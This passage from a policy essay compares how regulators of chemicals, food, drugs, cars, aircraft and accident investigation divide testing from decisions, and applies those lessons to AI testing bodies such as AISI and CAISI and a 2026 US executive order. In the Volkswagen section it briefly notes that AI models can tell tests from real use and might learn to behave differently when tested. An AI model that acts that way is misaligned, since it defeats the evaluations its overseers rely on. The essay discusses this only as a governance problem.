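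Saccharin, formaldehyde and asbestos were among the substances in dispute. Critics accused the regulators of deciding first and then distorting the science to justify the decision. In 1980 Congressman William Wampler introduced a bill to create a National Science Council of 15 full-time scientists, who would settle disputed scientific questions within 90 days. Their answers would have bound the regulators, but the council would have had no say over what to do about them. An industry group, the American Industrial Health Council, wanted a similar panel with an advisory role.

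At Congress's request, the National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* in 1983. The committee that wrote it included university scientists, a car workers' union official and a chemical company employee.

The National Research Council committee used "risk assessment" for the scientific work of finding out how a hazard affects people's health. It used "risk management" for choosing what to do about the hazard, which also involves costs, engineering and politics. The committee divided assessment into four steps, which have rough counterparts in AI testing.

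| Step | Question about a chemical | Rough counterpart for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Does it cause the illness? | Can the model carry out the attack at all? |
| Dose-response assessment | How does the chance of illness change with the dose? | How does the success rate change with the token budget? |
| Exposure assessment | How much of it do people take in? | Who can use the model, and with which safeguards? |
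| Risk characterisation | How large is the risk, and how uncertain? | How much harm is likely, and how uncertain is the estimate? |

AISI's published hacking tests mostly cover the first two rows, and the other two need evidence from outside the laboratory.

The committee thought that risk assessment involved policy judgments as well as science. Researchers who know what large doses of a chemical do to rats need a mathematical model to estimate what small doses do to people, and several models may fit the data. Choosing the most cautious one is partly a policy judgment, which the committee called "risk assessment policy". In AI testing, choosing a token budget is the same kind of judgment. By contrast, deciding whether a given risk of cyberattacks justifies delaying a model is risk management.

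### The arguments for separation

Setting a capability line means deciding how much risk society will accept, and scientists have no special authority over that decision. If a test shows that a model takes over a practice network 60% of the time, someone still has to decide whether the country should tolerate that in exchange for better software. If politicians decide and get it wrong, voters can at least remove them.

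This is a strong argument against letting testers set the line, but a much weaker one against letting them apply it, because a tester who applies a rule that ministers fixed in advance makes few political choices.

Testers who have to defend a rule may also slant their findings to support it. The National Research Council's *Organizational Arrangements for Risk Assessment*, a chapter of the 1983 report, describes critics' claims that chemical regulators who expected to end up in court overstated the dangers of substances they had decided to regulate and understated the dangers of those they had decided to leave alone. An AI institute that had publicly ruled against a model could likewise be tempted to overstate the model's dangers if a second test gave a lower score.

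But when the National Research Council's committee compared agencies, it found no clear evidence that separating the staff reduced this influence. A separate tester also has its own interests. AISI, for example, has no rule to defend, but it needs companies to keep giving it models.

A more serious worry is that a decision-maker that controls the tests can order the result it wants or withhold one it doesn't. The 2026 reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models would be an example, if accurate.

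A dispute over the sweetener aspartame shows how an independent finding can help. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let three independent scientists hear the evidence, and they concluded that it should not approve aspartame. The FDA's commissioner overruled them in a written opinion that questioned their science and corrected their reading of the law. The commissioner kept the final say, but outsiders could compare the two sets of reasons. This required only a written finding by people who didn't work for the commissioner, not a separate organisation. A separate organisation would still be open to pressure if ministers could cut its budget or replace its director.

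Separate bodies can also catch each other's mistakes, provided that both can do the work. Suppose one team finds 80% of dangerous models, and the government splits it into two smaller teams that independently find 55% each. The chance that at least one of them catches a dangerous model is 1 − 0.45², or about 80%, so the split doesn't improve detection. If the smaller teams find fewer than 55%, or tend to make the same mistakes, the split makes detection worse. A decision-maker with no technical staff provides even less of a check, because it has to take the results on trust.

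Outside review is a cheaper check than separating the tester from the decision-maker. The Environmental Protection Agency's pesticide office had to have a panel of outside scientists review its proposals to cancel or restrict pesticides. The committee found that the office's final assessments were generally of high quality and that the public and the companies accepted them.

### How separation worked in workplace safety

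The United States separated assessors from decision-makers in workplace safety in 1970, and the results were poor. Congress created the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) to study hazards and recommend limits, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set the legal limits.

By May 1982 NIOSH had sent OSHA reports on nearly 100 substances and other subjects. Over about ten years, OSHA issued permanent health standards for only 23 substances or processes, 14 of them in a single rule. The National Research Council blamed the difficulty of coordinating two organisations in different places and under different departments. Before 1976 OSHA had little or no say in which substances NIOSH studied, so NIOSH's reports often had little to do with OSHA's plans. An AI institute could likewise spend months studying a danger that nobody with power over models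 intended to address.

OSHA later hired its own health scientists, partly because a court had told it to review for itself the studies behind its standards. The government was then paying two groups of scientists to do similar work. Such duplication would be a bigger problem in AI testing, where CAISI has only about 30 staff. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) noted that the British government had given existing regulators £10 million to build their AI capabilities, a small fraction of AISI's funding. It suggested that AISI could share its tools and some of its information with those regulators. Each regulator would then not need to build its own laboratory, though it would still need people who could understand the results. The European AI Office avoids the duplication by both testing and enforcing.

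Even separation within one organisation requires enough people. OSHA planned for one office to assess cancer risks while another drafted the rules, but it was so short of staff that individuals had to do both jobs. If CAISI set up a similar division at its present size, the same people might still end up doing both.

Officials can also misunderstand findings when testers hand them over. The 1983 committee wanted regulators to talk directly to assessors to learn how good the evidence was and how much the conclusions depended on assumptions. An official who read that GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over AISI's practice network every time might be too alarmed, not knowing that nobody was guarding the network. Another might dismiss the exercise as artificial, not knowing that an older model had failed it. A good written report would include both facts, but officials couldn't ask follow-up questions as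 they could in a conversation with the testers.

Warnings are easy to ignore when ignoring them has no consequences. Under the definition of accountability that Rost uses, somebody must be able to see what was done, demand an explanation and impose consequences. AISI can help only with the first of these, and no rule requires anybody to tell Parliament when a company refuses AISI access. A law could require a minister or company to reply to AISI's warnings in writing by a deadline, which would make the warnings harder to ignore but give AISI no power over releases.

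NIOSH and OSHA could also blame each other, as an AI company and a testing institute can. NIOSH could say that it had sent its report, and OSHA could say that the report was about the wrong substance. If a single organisation did both jobs, its departments could still blame each other, but the organisation itself couldn't use that excuse. Naming the person responsible for each step would help in either case.

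### What the 1983 committee recommended

The committee recommended that regulators keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking, but it advised against moving assessment to a completely separate organisation because it expected considerable disruption and was unsure of the benefits. It thought the basic problem was a lack of data about the chemicals, which reorganising the scientists would not fix.

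The committee preferred a set of written steps. Before deciding whether to regulate a substance, an agency would publish a detailed assessment that distinguished its scientific grounds from its policy grounds. Independent scientists would review the assessment before the agency announced a plan, because agencies are less receptive to criticism once they have committed to one. The review would not bind the agency, which had to remain responsible for its decision. All agencies would also follow shared guidelines on recurring judgments, such as how to estimate the effects of small doses.

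The committee wanted outside scientists to also review decisions not to regulate. This would be especially useful for AI, because a government that leaves a model alone may produce no document for anyone to criticise. Requiring it to explain why it did not act on a worrying test result would create one.

These recommendations are sensible, but the evidence behind the advice against separation is limited. The committee acknowledged that it had little data and relied heavily on its members' experience. It concentrated on American agencies in the 1970s and chose not to study other countries because it considered their political systems too different. The American agencies also had the power to regulate, so the committee could recommend keeping the assessors inside them, whereas Britain has no frontier AI regulator that could house AISI.

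A later committee went further towards joining the two activities. It proposed that the EPA begin by listing the possible responses to a hazard and the analysis needed to choose between them, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Panel Calls for Changes to EPA's Risk Assessments* (2008). Gekker and colleagues similarly recommend that AI testers start from the decision, though a tester who never speaks to the decision-maker will find that hard.

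### The European Food Safety Authority

Europe chose separate organisations after the crisis over mad cow disease (bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle that people can catch by eating infected beef. Szawlowska writes in *Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Regulation* that the existing system could not control the crisis and that regulators needed to win back consumers' confidence.

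The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) created the European Food Safety Authority, which assesses risks and gives scientific opinions. The European Commission and the member states decide what to do about those risks. Food Safety News' *Risk assessment vs risk management* (2014) explains that the separation is meant to make the distinction between science and politics clear.

Europe had a reason to separate assessment from decision-making that the American committee did not have to consider. After the EU lifted its ban on British beef, France kept its own ban on the advice of French scientists, and the Commission took France to court. An assessor independent of both France and the Commission had a better chance of convincing them. That independence matters less within a single government, but it would matter if Britain and the United States ever wanted a common verdict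 on an AI model.

In 2013 EFSA reported that three pesticides posed a risk to bees, and the Commission proposed to restrict their use. According to Food Safety Magazine, member states first voted 13 to 9 in favour, with five abstentions, and then 15 to 8, with four abstentions. Neither vote reached the required majority, which takes account of each country's population, so the Commission used its right to go ahead with the restrictions.

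The governments had the same scientific reports but voted differently. They may have accepted different levels of risk, or some of them may not have believed EFSA. The vote totals can't show which explanation is right.

GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified (GM) crops, says the Commission has also departed from EFSA's advice. EFSA wanted a fairly light risk assessment for plants made with newer genetic techniques. The Commission proposed dropping it for plants it considered equivalent to conventionally bred ones, which GMWatch estimates would exempt about 94% of new GM plants. The group accuses the Commission of giving in to industry and wrongly claiming EFSA's support.

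GMWatch has a strong interest in the dispute, and its account of the Commission's motives is hard to check. The Commission was entitled to decide that a risk was small enough to accept. But if it claimed that EFSA had recommended no assessment at all, critics could cite EFSA's own opinion to challenge that claim. This is an advantage of separation, but it depends on EFSA's ability to publish its opinions under its own name. Critics could not make such a challenge if a separate tester had to keep its findings secret.

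### Promoting an industry and policing it

A different conflict arises when the same people must both promote and police an industry. The US Atomic Energy Commission developed nuclear technology, encouraged companies to use it and licensed their power plants. In June 1974 the Senate Committee on Government Operations reported growing criticism that these jobs were in "basic conflict" (*Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*).

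President Ford signed the law dividing the commission that October. Its two successors began work on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulation, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over research and development. Congress wanted to end the conflict, but also to bring scattered energy research programmes together during an energy crisis.

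The Atomic Energy Commission already had a separate regulatory division, but the same commissioners oversaw both regulating reactors and getting more of them built. Congress went further and split these jobs between agencies, using the division as the basis for the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It kept testing and decisions together, since the new commission both assesses the safety of reactors and decides whether to license them.

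The same questions can be asked about CAISI and AISI.

| Question | Atomic Energy Commission | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its own mandate include promoting the industry? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the people above it promote the industry? | The same commissioners ran both sides | Yes, in the Commerce Department | Yes, ministers want wider use of AI |
| Can it or the people above it restrict a product? | Yes, by refusing a licence | Yes, through export controls on disputed legal ground | No |

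CAISI has the more serious conflict. It has commercial goals of its own, and its parent department is responsible for both the industry's success and the export controls that can take a model off the market. The department might treat companies it wanted to promote more leniently than others, and outsiders would struggle to tell favouritism from an honest judgment about risk. Moving CAISI to another department would not resolve the conflict if its own mandate still included promoting the industry.

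AISI itself does not have to promote the industry, but the ministers who oversee it want AI to spread and can change its work without a vote in Parliament.

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier British body, was supposed to become independent but never did, and the Tony Blair Institute says this made it less effective. The think tank recommends putting AISI on a statutory footing and suggests the National Data Guardian as a model. The Guardian is independent by statute of the health department and produces guidance, while a different body has the regulatory powers.

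### When a separate organisation is worth the cost

Written procedures within one organisation address most of the arguments for separation. Ministers can set the line before testing begins, so that the testers do not make the political choice. Published findings and outside review make it harder to distort a result, without dividing a small group of experts in two.

Written steps are less effective against a determined superior, who can stop the testers from publishing anything. The testers would need a legal right to publish and a director whom ministers could not easily dismiss. A separate organisation would make those protections easier to defend, but it would be little use without them.

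The case for separate organisations is strongest when the people in charge have conflicting goals. A commerce secretary required to publish CAISI's findings would still be supposed to help American AI companies succeed. Separation can also encourage companies to be frank, as it did with pilots, but only if the enforcer can't use what the companies tell the tester.

None of this requires separate bodies to run the tests and give the verdict. An institute with no duty to promote AI could test a model, publish the results and state whether the model had crossed a line set by ministers, while somebody else decided the consequences. It would resemble the National Science Council that Wampler proposed in 1980. The 1983 committee feared that separating assessors from regulators would cut off communication between them. That is a good reason to make such an institute consult whoever has to act on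 its verdicts. But AISI has no regulator to be separated from, so the committee's fear is a weaker reason to deny it the power to give verdicts.

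## How drugs, cars and aircraft divide testing from approval

Regulators of drugs, cars and aircraft can keep a product off the market or make the manufacturer fix it, which AISI and CAISI cannot do. Yet these regulators leave most of the testing to others. Drug companies run their own clinical trials, and Boeing employees check much of Boeing's work on the government's behalf. AISI, which tests models on practice networks, does more of its own testing than the US drug regulator, the FDA, does before approving a drug.

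These regimes therefore offer little guidance on how to run a government laboratory. They are more useful for showing what goes wrong when officials have to judge a product mainly on evidence from its maker.

### Drugs: the company tests and the FDA decides

American law requires a new drug to be safe and effective for its intended use. A company first tests it in the laboratory and on animals, then asks the FDA for permission to try it on people. Early trials look for side effects and a suitable dose in a small group. Later trials can involve thousands of patients and usually compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company and the FDA can discuss a trial's design and agree on what would count as success before anyone sees the results.

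The company then submits its data and proposed label. The FDA can refuse to consider an incomplete application, as ProPharma's *What to Expect During the NDA Review Process* explains. Otherwise, a team of physicians, statisticians, chemists, pharmacologists and other scientists reviews it, according to the University of North Carolina's guide *U.S. New Drug Application & FDA Approvals*.

The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months. Its target is six months for a priority review, which is generally for a drug that would greatly improve the treatment of a serious condition, according to GAO's *FDA Drug Approval* (2020). If the active ingredient is new, the clock starts 60 days after the company applies, so the full wait is about a year for a standard review and eight months for a priority review. The Alzheimer's drug benzgalantamine took one day less than ten months, going by the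 dates in Pharmacy Times (2025). If the FDA misses its target, the company still cannot sell the drug.

The FDA approved 68% of standard applications and 76% of priority applications filed in fiscal 2024 on first review, according to its preliminary figures. A company whose application is refused can gather more evidence and try again, so a refusal often means only that the evidence is not good enough yet. An AI arbiter could give the same answer when a test result is too uncertain to support a decision.

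Drug companies pay fees towards the cost of these reviews. Congress also requires the FDA to discuss its review targets with the industry and the public, and the FDA's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* sets out the resulting targets. Similar fees could pay for many more testers at CAISI. But AI companies would probably want a say in the deadlines in return, and a short deadline makes it easier to miss a danger.

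### Advisers whose votes do not bind the FDA

For some drugs, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts for advice. The FDA's *The New Drug Approval Process* lists the usual reasons, including major safety concerns and the chance that a drug could greatly change treatment. The experts usually discuss the evidence in public and often vote, but the FDA does not have to follow their advice.

The FDA usually follows the votes of its advisory committees. RAPS, a professional body for people who work in regulation, reports on a study in which the FDA followed 262 of 298 committee votes, or 88%. Among votes in favour of approving a new drug, it followed 142 of 147. These figures can't prove that the committees changed any decisions, because the FDA's staff had seen the same data and might have reached the same conclusion alone. When the FDA and its committees disagreed between 2008 and 2015, the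 FDA tended to be less willing to approve new products, according to *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*.

In the best-known recent disagreement, the FDA approved Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm in 2021 after its advisers had overwhelmingly rejected it. Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions* describes shock and outrage in some circles. Medicare, the federal health insurer for older Americans, later restricted payment for the drug mostly to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen gave it up in 2024. The advisers had no power over the FDA, but their objections were public, so doctors and insurers could take them into account.

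After the dispute, many committee members said in a survey that an overwhelmingly negative vote should prevent approval, according to HBW Insight's *US FDA Advisory Committee Members Say Votes Should More Directly Affect Agency*. The committees would then decide the clearest cases. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, leaned towards fewer votes, saying in 2023 that the purpose of a committee "is not to produce gladiator votes". Public Citizen, a consumer group, wanted the FDA to keep asking committees to vote on central questions, such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks.

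Califf had a point, since a vote can reduce a careful discussion to a score. But without a vote, outsiders have a much harder time telling whether the FDA has overruled its advisers. AISI's reports on AI models have the same weakness. They contain detailed measurements but no verdict, so a company that releases a model afterwards never visibly contradicts AISI.

### Cars in the European Union

A manufacturer needs approval before it can sell a new type of car in the EU. European law sets the standards, including limits on exhaust emissions. The manufacturer applies to an authority in one member state, whose approval is valid throughout the EU. Under the current regulation (European Union, 2018), laboratories called technical services carry out tests under the authority's responsibility, and the authority decides whether to approve the car.

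In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. Software in its diesel cars recognised the official laboratory test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. American and European regulators had approved the cars. Researchers at West Virginia University helped to expose the fraud by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

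Keeping the laboratory separate from the authority did not help in Volkswagen's case, because both relied on a test that the car's software could detect. AI testers face a similar problem, because models can often tell a test from real use. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that behaved differently in tests, but a model might learn to do this without anyone intending it.

The European Commission proposed a reform of vehicle type approval in 2016, and the EU adopted it in May 2018, according to Autovista24's *New EU regulation on vehicle type approval and checks comes into effect*. It has applied since September 2020. Authorities had mainly tested prototypes before approval, but now they must also make regular spot checks on approved vehicles, and the results become public, as VDA, the German car industry's association, explains. Manufacturers must give outside checkers access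 to their cars' software protocols, according to Legalblog.ie's *Surveillance Vehicles [EU]*.

The reform also changed who can act on a bad result. Under the old system, the country that had approved a car was responsible for fixing any problems, and neither the Commission nor any other country could start a recall, according to *New EU type-approval rules for safer and cleaner cars*. An authority therefore had to act against a car it had approved itself, perhaps one made by a large local employer. Now any member state can take measures against unlawful cars on its own territory without waiting for the country that approved them. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls across the EU and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car, Just Auto reports.

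Independent auditors now examine the laboratories, and the national authorities review one another. A laboratory that falsifies results can be penalised, and the Commission publishes summaries of the authorities' reviews, according to the European Parliament.

The EU still separates testing from approval, but it no longer relies on a single approval decision. A body that clears AI models for release would need a similar check. If a model it had cleared later proved dangerous, it would be reluctant to reopen the case, so another body should be able to test the released model and act on the result.

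### Cars in the United States

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets the safety standards, and the manufacturer declares on a label that the car meets them. The manufacturer doesn't need NHTSA's approval before selling the car. NHTSA buys and tests some cars, investigates complaints and can order a recall, though manufacturers start most recalls themselves. Emissions are an exception, because a new model needs a certificate from the EPA before it goes on sale.

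This system lets safe cars reach buyers without waiting for government approval, but it depends on someone noticing defects soon afterwards. In 2014 General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. Some GM employees had known about the problem for about ten years. NHTSA had considered opening an investigation years earlier and decided against it. A compensation fund linked the defect to 124 deaths.

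The arrangement for frontier AI looks like self-certification for cars, except that AI companies judge their products mostly against thresholds they set themselves, and neither Britain nor the United States has a body with NHTSA's clear authority to order a recall. Withdrawing a model that runs on its developer's computers would be much quicker than repairing millions of cars, but a recall could not work for an open-weight model.

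Self-certification also suits dangers that appear gradually. Investigators can compare scattered crashes and find a faulty switch before every car fails, though people may already have died. If the first serious failure of an AI model could be a disaster, a check after release might come too late.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA sets safety standards for aircraft, certifies each new design and can ground an aircraft that proves unsafe. It also lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking. At Boeing, these "authorized representatives" are paid by the company but decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of a design meet the rules. The FAA gets help from people who know the aircraft well, and doesn't have to employ enough engineers to check everything itself.

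The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. The aircraft had new software called MCAS that could push its nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on only one of the two sensors that measured the angle at which the aircraft met the air. In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. A similar failure led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

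The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes four cases in which Boeing's representatives failed to serve the FAA's interests. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have led to more scrutiny and pilot training. Four representatives knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four had told the FAA about the test.

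In 2016 another representative worried about faulty sensor readings and about MCAS activating repeatedly, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not pass them to the FAA. In the fourth case, Boeing knew that a warning light did not work on many of the aircraft it was delivering.

Staying silent in these cases did not always break the FAA's rules. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of those who replied said they felt "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it, which may help explain why representatives kept quiet.

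The FAA made mistakes of its own. In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the tail more strongly at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. FAA managers had also overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. Bringing all the checking inside the FAA would not have stopped managers from overruling experts.

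The committee's Democratic staff wrote this account, so it represents one party's view of an agency run by a Republican administration. But it draws on about 600,000 pages of records, including Boeing's internal emails, and its central facts don't depend on the staff's politics. Boeing and the FAA both suggested the certification had complied with the rules. The committee replied that if a compliant model could crash twice in five months, the rules were at fault.

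An AI institute with too few testers might be tempted to delegate in the same way. If a company's engineer acted for the government while the company decided the engineer's pay and promotion, the government might never learn what the engineer knew about the model's dangers.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but tightened the rules for it. The FAA must now approve the people whom large manufacturers choose to act on the FAA's behalf. Managers who harass or interfere with those representatives face fines. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. For the most critical features, the FAA must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates the decision. The act also protects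 whistleblowers at manufacturers.

These changes address what went wrong with MCAS. They did not prevent a different failure in January 2024, when a panel came off a nearly new 737-9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* blames Boeing's training and oversight of factory workers, and lists ineffective FAA inspection as a contributing factor. The mistake happened in the factory, whereas the 2020 law had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs.

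### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aviation accidents in the United States and serious accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends changes, but it can't make anyone adopt them. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, because an accident might expose failings in the department's own regulation.

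The NTSB publishes its findings and names the companies and agencies whose failings contributed to an accident, whereas NASA's confidential reporting scheme removes the names of airlines. When the NTSB sends a recommendation to the transportation secretary, *Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires a written reply within 90 days. The secretary must say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it, and give a timetable for the accepted parts and detailed reasons for any refusal. The NTSB must put the recommendation and the reply in a free public database.

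In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) ordered its agencies to answer urgent recommendations within 30 days, meet the NTSB at least once a quarter, and tell the department's leaders about serious disagreements.

By the end of 2025 the NTSB had issued more than 15,700 recommendations and closed over 13,000, and the recipients had carried out 82% of the closed ones. That is a high rate for a body that can't force anyone to act, but it overstates the NTSB's success a little because it leaves out recommendations that are still open. These include 197 to federal transport agencies whose responses the NTSB considers unacceptable, 60 of them to the FAA and 62 to NHTSA. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. Rates that steady are probably running totals, which can hide a bad year. In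 2025 the NTSB closed 15 recommendations to the FAA and considered the result acceptable in only nine.

Some of the adopted changes might also have happened anyway, and investigators may avoid recommending changes they know nobody will accept. Even successful recommendations usually take several years, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that hundreds had remained unresolved for years while agencies debated whether the safety benefits were worth the cost.

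The NTSB's response to a January 2025 collision shows both its influence and its limits. An airliner and an army helicopter collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. In March the NTSB issued urgent recommendations about keeping helicopters and aircraft apart there, and the transportation secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB finished its investigation in January 2026 with 50 recommendations. Six months later its chair was publicly pressing for action (Homendy, 2026, *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

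In September the NTSB called the FAA's replies to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable (Shepardson, 2026, *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The main dispute was over ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. Homendy said it could have warned the airliner's pilots 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not agreed to require it. The FAA's head said the agency could act alone but would prefer direction from Congress.

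Congress had not settled the matter either. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in response to the collision, but the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. In April the House passed a rival bill by 396 votes to 10. The NTSB had persuaded large majorities in both chambers that something should change, but this had not put the equipment into aircraft.

The NTSB is the best example here of a body that has influence but cannot order changes. It publishes a judgment on each reply to its recommendations, and AISI could do the same. If AISI reported a weakness and the company responded with a new safeguard, AISI could state publicly whether the safeguard dealt with the problem. This would put pressure on the company without giving AISI authority over the release.

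But the NTSB has binding power over evidence. It can inspect and test wreckage and do whatever else an investigation needs, even if the manufacturer objects. If Boeing could refuse to let investigators see a crashed aircraft, the NTSB's reports would be far less useful. Copying the NTSB would therefore mean giving AISI a legal right of access.

The NTSB also has a separate role as a judge, hearing appeals from pilots whose licences the FAA has suspended. It received 284 appeals over aviation certificates in 2025. Ruling on these cases has not stopped it from being a respected adviser on accidents, though it does not need pilots' permission for either job.

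### Where the comparison with AI fails

An approved drug keeps the same active ingredient from year to year, and its maker needs the FDA's agreement for important changes. AI companies change their products frequently. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 ten weeks after Mythos 5.1. A ten-month review that began with the first launch would end almost eight months after the second. Even if a company had only 90 days to reply to a warning issued at the first launch, the deadline would fall about three weeks after the second.

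Aircraft also change, and the redesign of MCAS shows the danger of officials assessing an outdated version. The FAA at least had rules about which changes a manufacturer had to submit. An AI arbiter would need similar rules for new training, weaker safeguards and tools that let a model work for longer.

These industries also have better tests. European emissions law sets a limit for each pollutant and a procedure for measuring it. Drug trials rely more on judgment, but they measure effects on patients who take the drug. AI testers have only practice networks and other stand-ins, and they have not agreed on which ones to use or what level of success is too high. Agreement alone would not be enough, since companies can cheat on an agreed test, as Volkswagen did on emissions.

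The lack of legal access to evidence is the easiest gap to close. A drug company that withholds its trial data gets no approval, and a European carmaker has to let outsiders examine its software. AISI and CAISI have no comparable power over AI companies. Better tests will take years of research, but Parliament or Congress could give the institutes a right of access by passing a law.

Nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so the lack of tests is a good reason not to copy the FDA's requirement that makers prove their products safe. It is a weaker reason not to copy the NTSB, which publishes its findings, says how confident it is about the cause, and leaves the remedy to others.

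| Regime | Who sets the standard | Who tests | Who gives the verdict | Who can stop the product | A failure and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Congress and the FDA | The company | The FDA | The FDA | The FDA approved Aduhelm against its advisers' vote; Biogen later gave the drug up |
| EU cars | The EU | Technical services | A national authority | National authorities and, since 2020, the Commission | Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests; the EU added checks after sale |
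| US cars (safety) | NHTSA | The manufacturer; NHTSA tests some cars after sale | The manufacturer at first, NHTSA afterwards | NHTSA, by ordering a recall | General Motors and NHTSA missed or ignored a faulty switch for years; a recall followed |
| US aircraft | The FAA | The manufacturer | The FAA, partly through the manufacturer's staff | The FAA | Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed; Congress tightened delegation |
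| US accident investigation | Regulators such as the FAA | The NTSB examines the evidence | The NTSB, on the cause only | Regulators, not the NTSB | The FAA did not agree to require ADS-B In after the 2025 collision; the NTSB called its reply unacceptable |

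## The US executive order that gives the threshold decision to the NSA

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gives the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the job of deciding when an AI model's hacking ability crosses a federal line. The NSA is a US intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. The director can designate a model a "covered frontier model". The order does not give the director the power to keep the model off the market, a power the FDA has over drugs.

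### The steps in section 3

Section 3 of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cyber-defence agency CISA 60 days to build the system. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

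Their first task was to create a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes covered. The order gives the threshold decision to the NSA director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department. Although NIST had a say in designing the process, the order does not require the director to consult it on the decision. The order does not mention CAISI at all.

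"Such a determination" could mean deciding where the threshold lies, whether a particular model has reached it, or both. Michelle De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, takes it to include designating models. That is probably right, since the order names nobody else to do it. On that reading, the NSA director sets this one threshold and also decides which models have reached it.

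The second task was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it early to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government can choose together. The 30 days are counted back from this early release, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order does not limit how long trusted partners can have the model before the public gets it.

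Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence, clearance or permit for new models. The five jobs are therefore divided as follows.

| Job | Under the order | What the order leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the line | The NSA director, for cyber capability | Lines for other dangers, such as biological weapons |
| Measuring the model | A classified process built by the Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Who runs the tests |
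| Giving the verdict | The NSA director, on the likeliest reading | How certain the director must be |
| Deciding the consequence | The company, which may offer early access | What happens if the government finds something alarming |
| Enforcing it | Nobody | Whether officials will use other laws |

### What a designation does

A company can refuse to share a covered model and release it the next day without breaking the order. It can also choose not to ask whether the model is covered, and then the NSA may have nothing to test before launch. If the company asks and disagrees with the answer, the order gives it no right it could enforce in court.

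The designation also serves a different purpose from most of the capability lines in companies' own policies, which call for stronger safeguards. "Covered" means something closer to "powerful enough that defenders should have it first" than to "too dangerous to release". In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the White House said the process was meant to secure critical infrastructure and strengthen the government's own cyber defences, and added, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." The order also tells officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so a model that crosses the federal line may reach some users sooner than it otherwise would.

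The NSA has some advantages in judging when a model crosses this line. It knows a great deal about hacking, much of it secret, and it does not share CAISI's mandate to promote American AI. But it may want to use the models it judges. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a memorandum, signed three days after the order, in which the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA could therefore be tempted to designate a model to get early access to it.

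### How the order changed from the May draft

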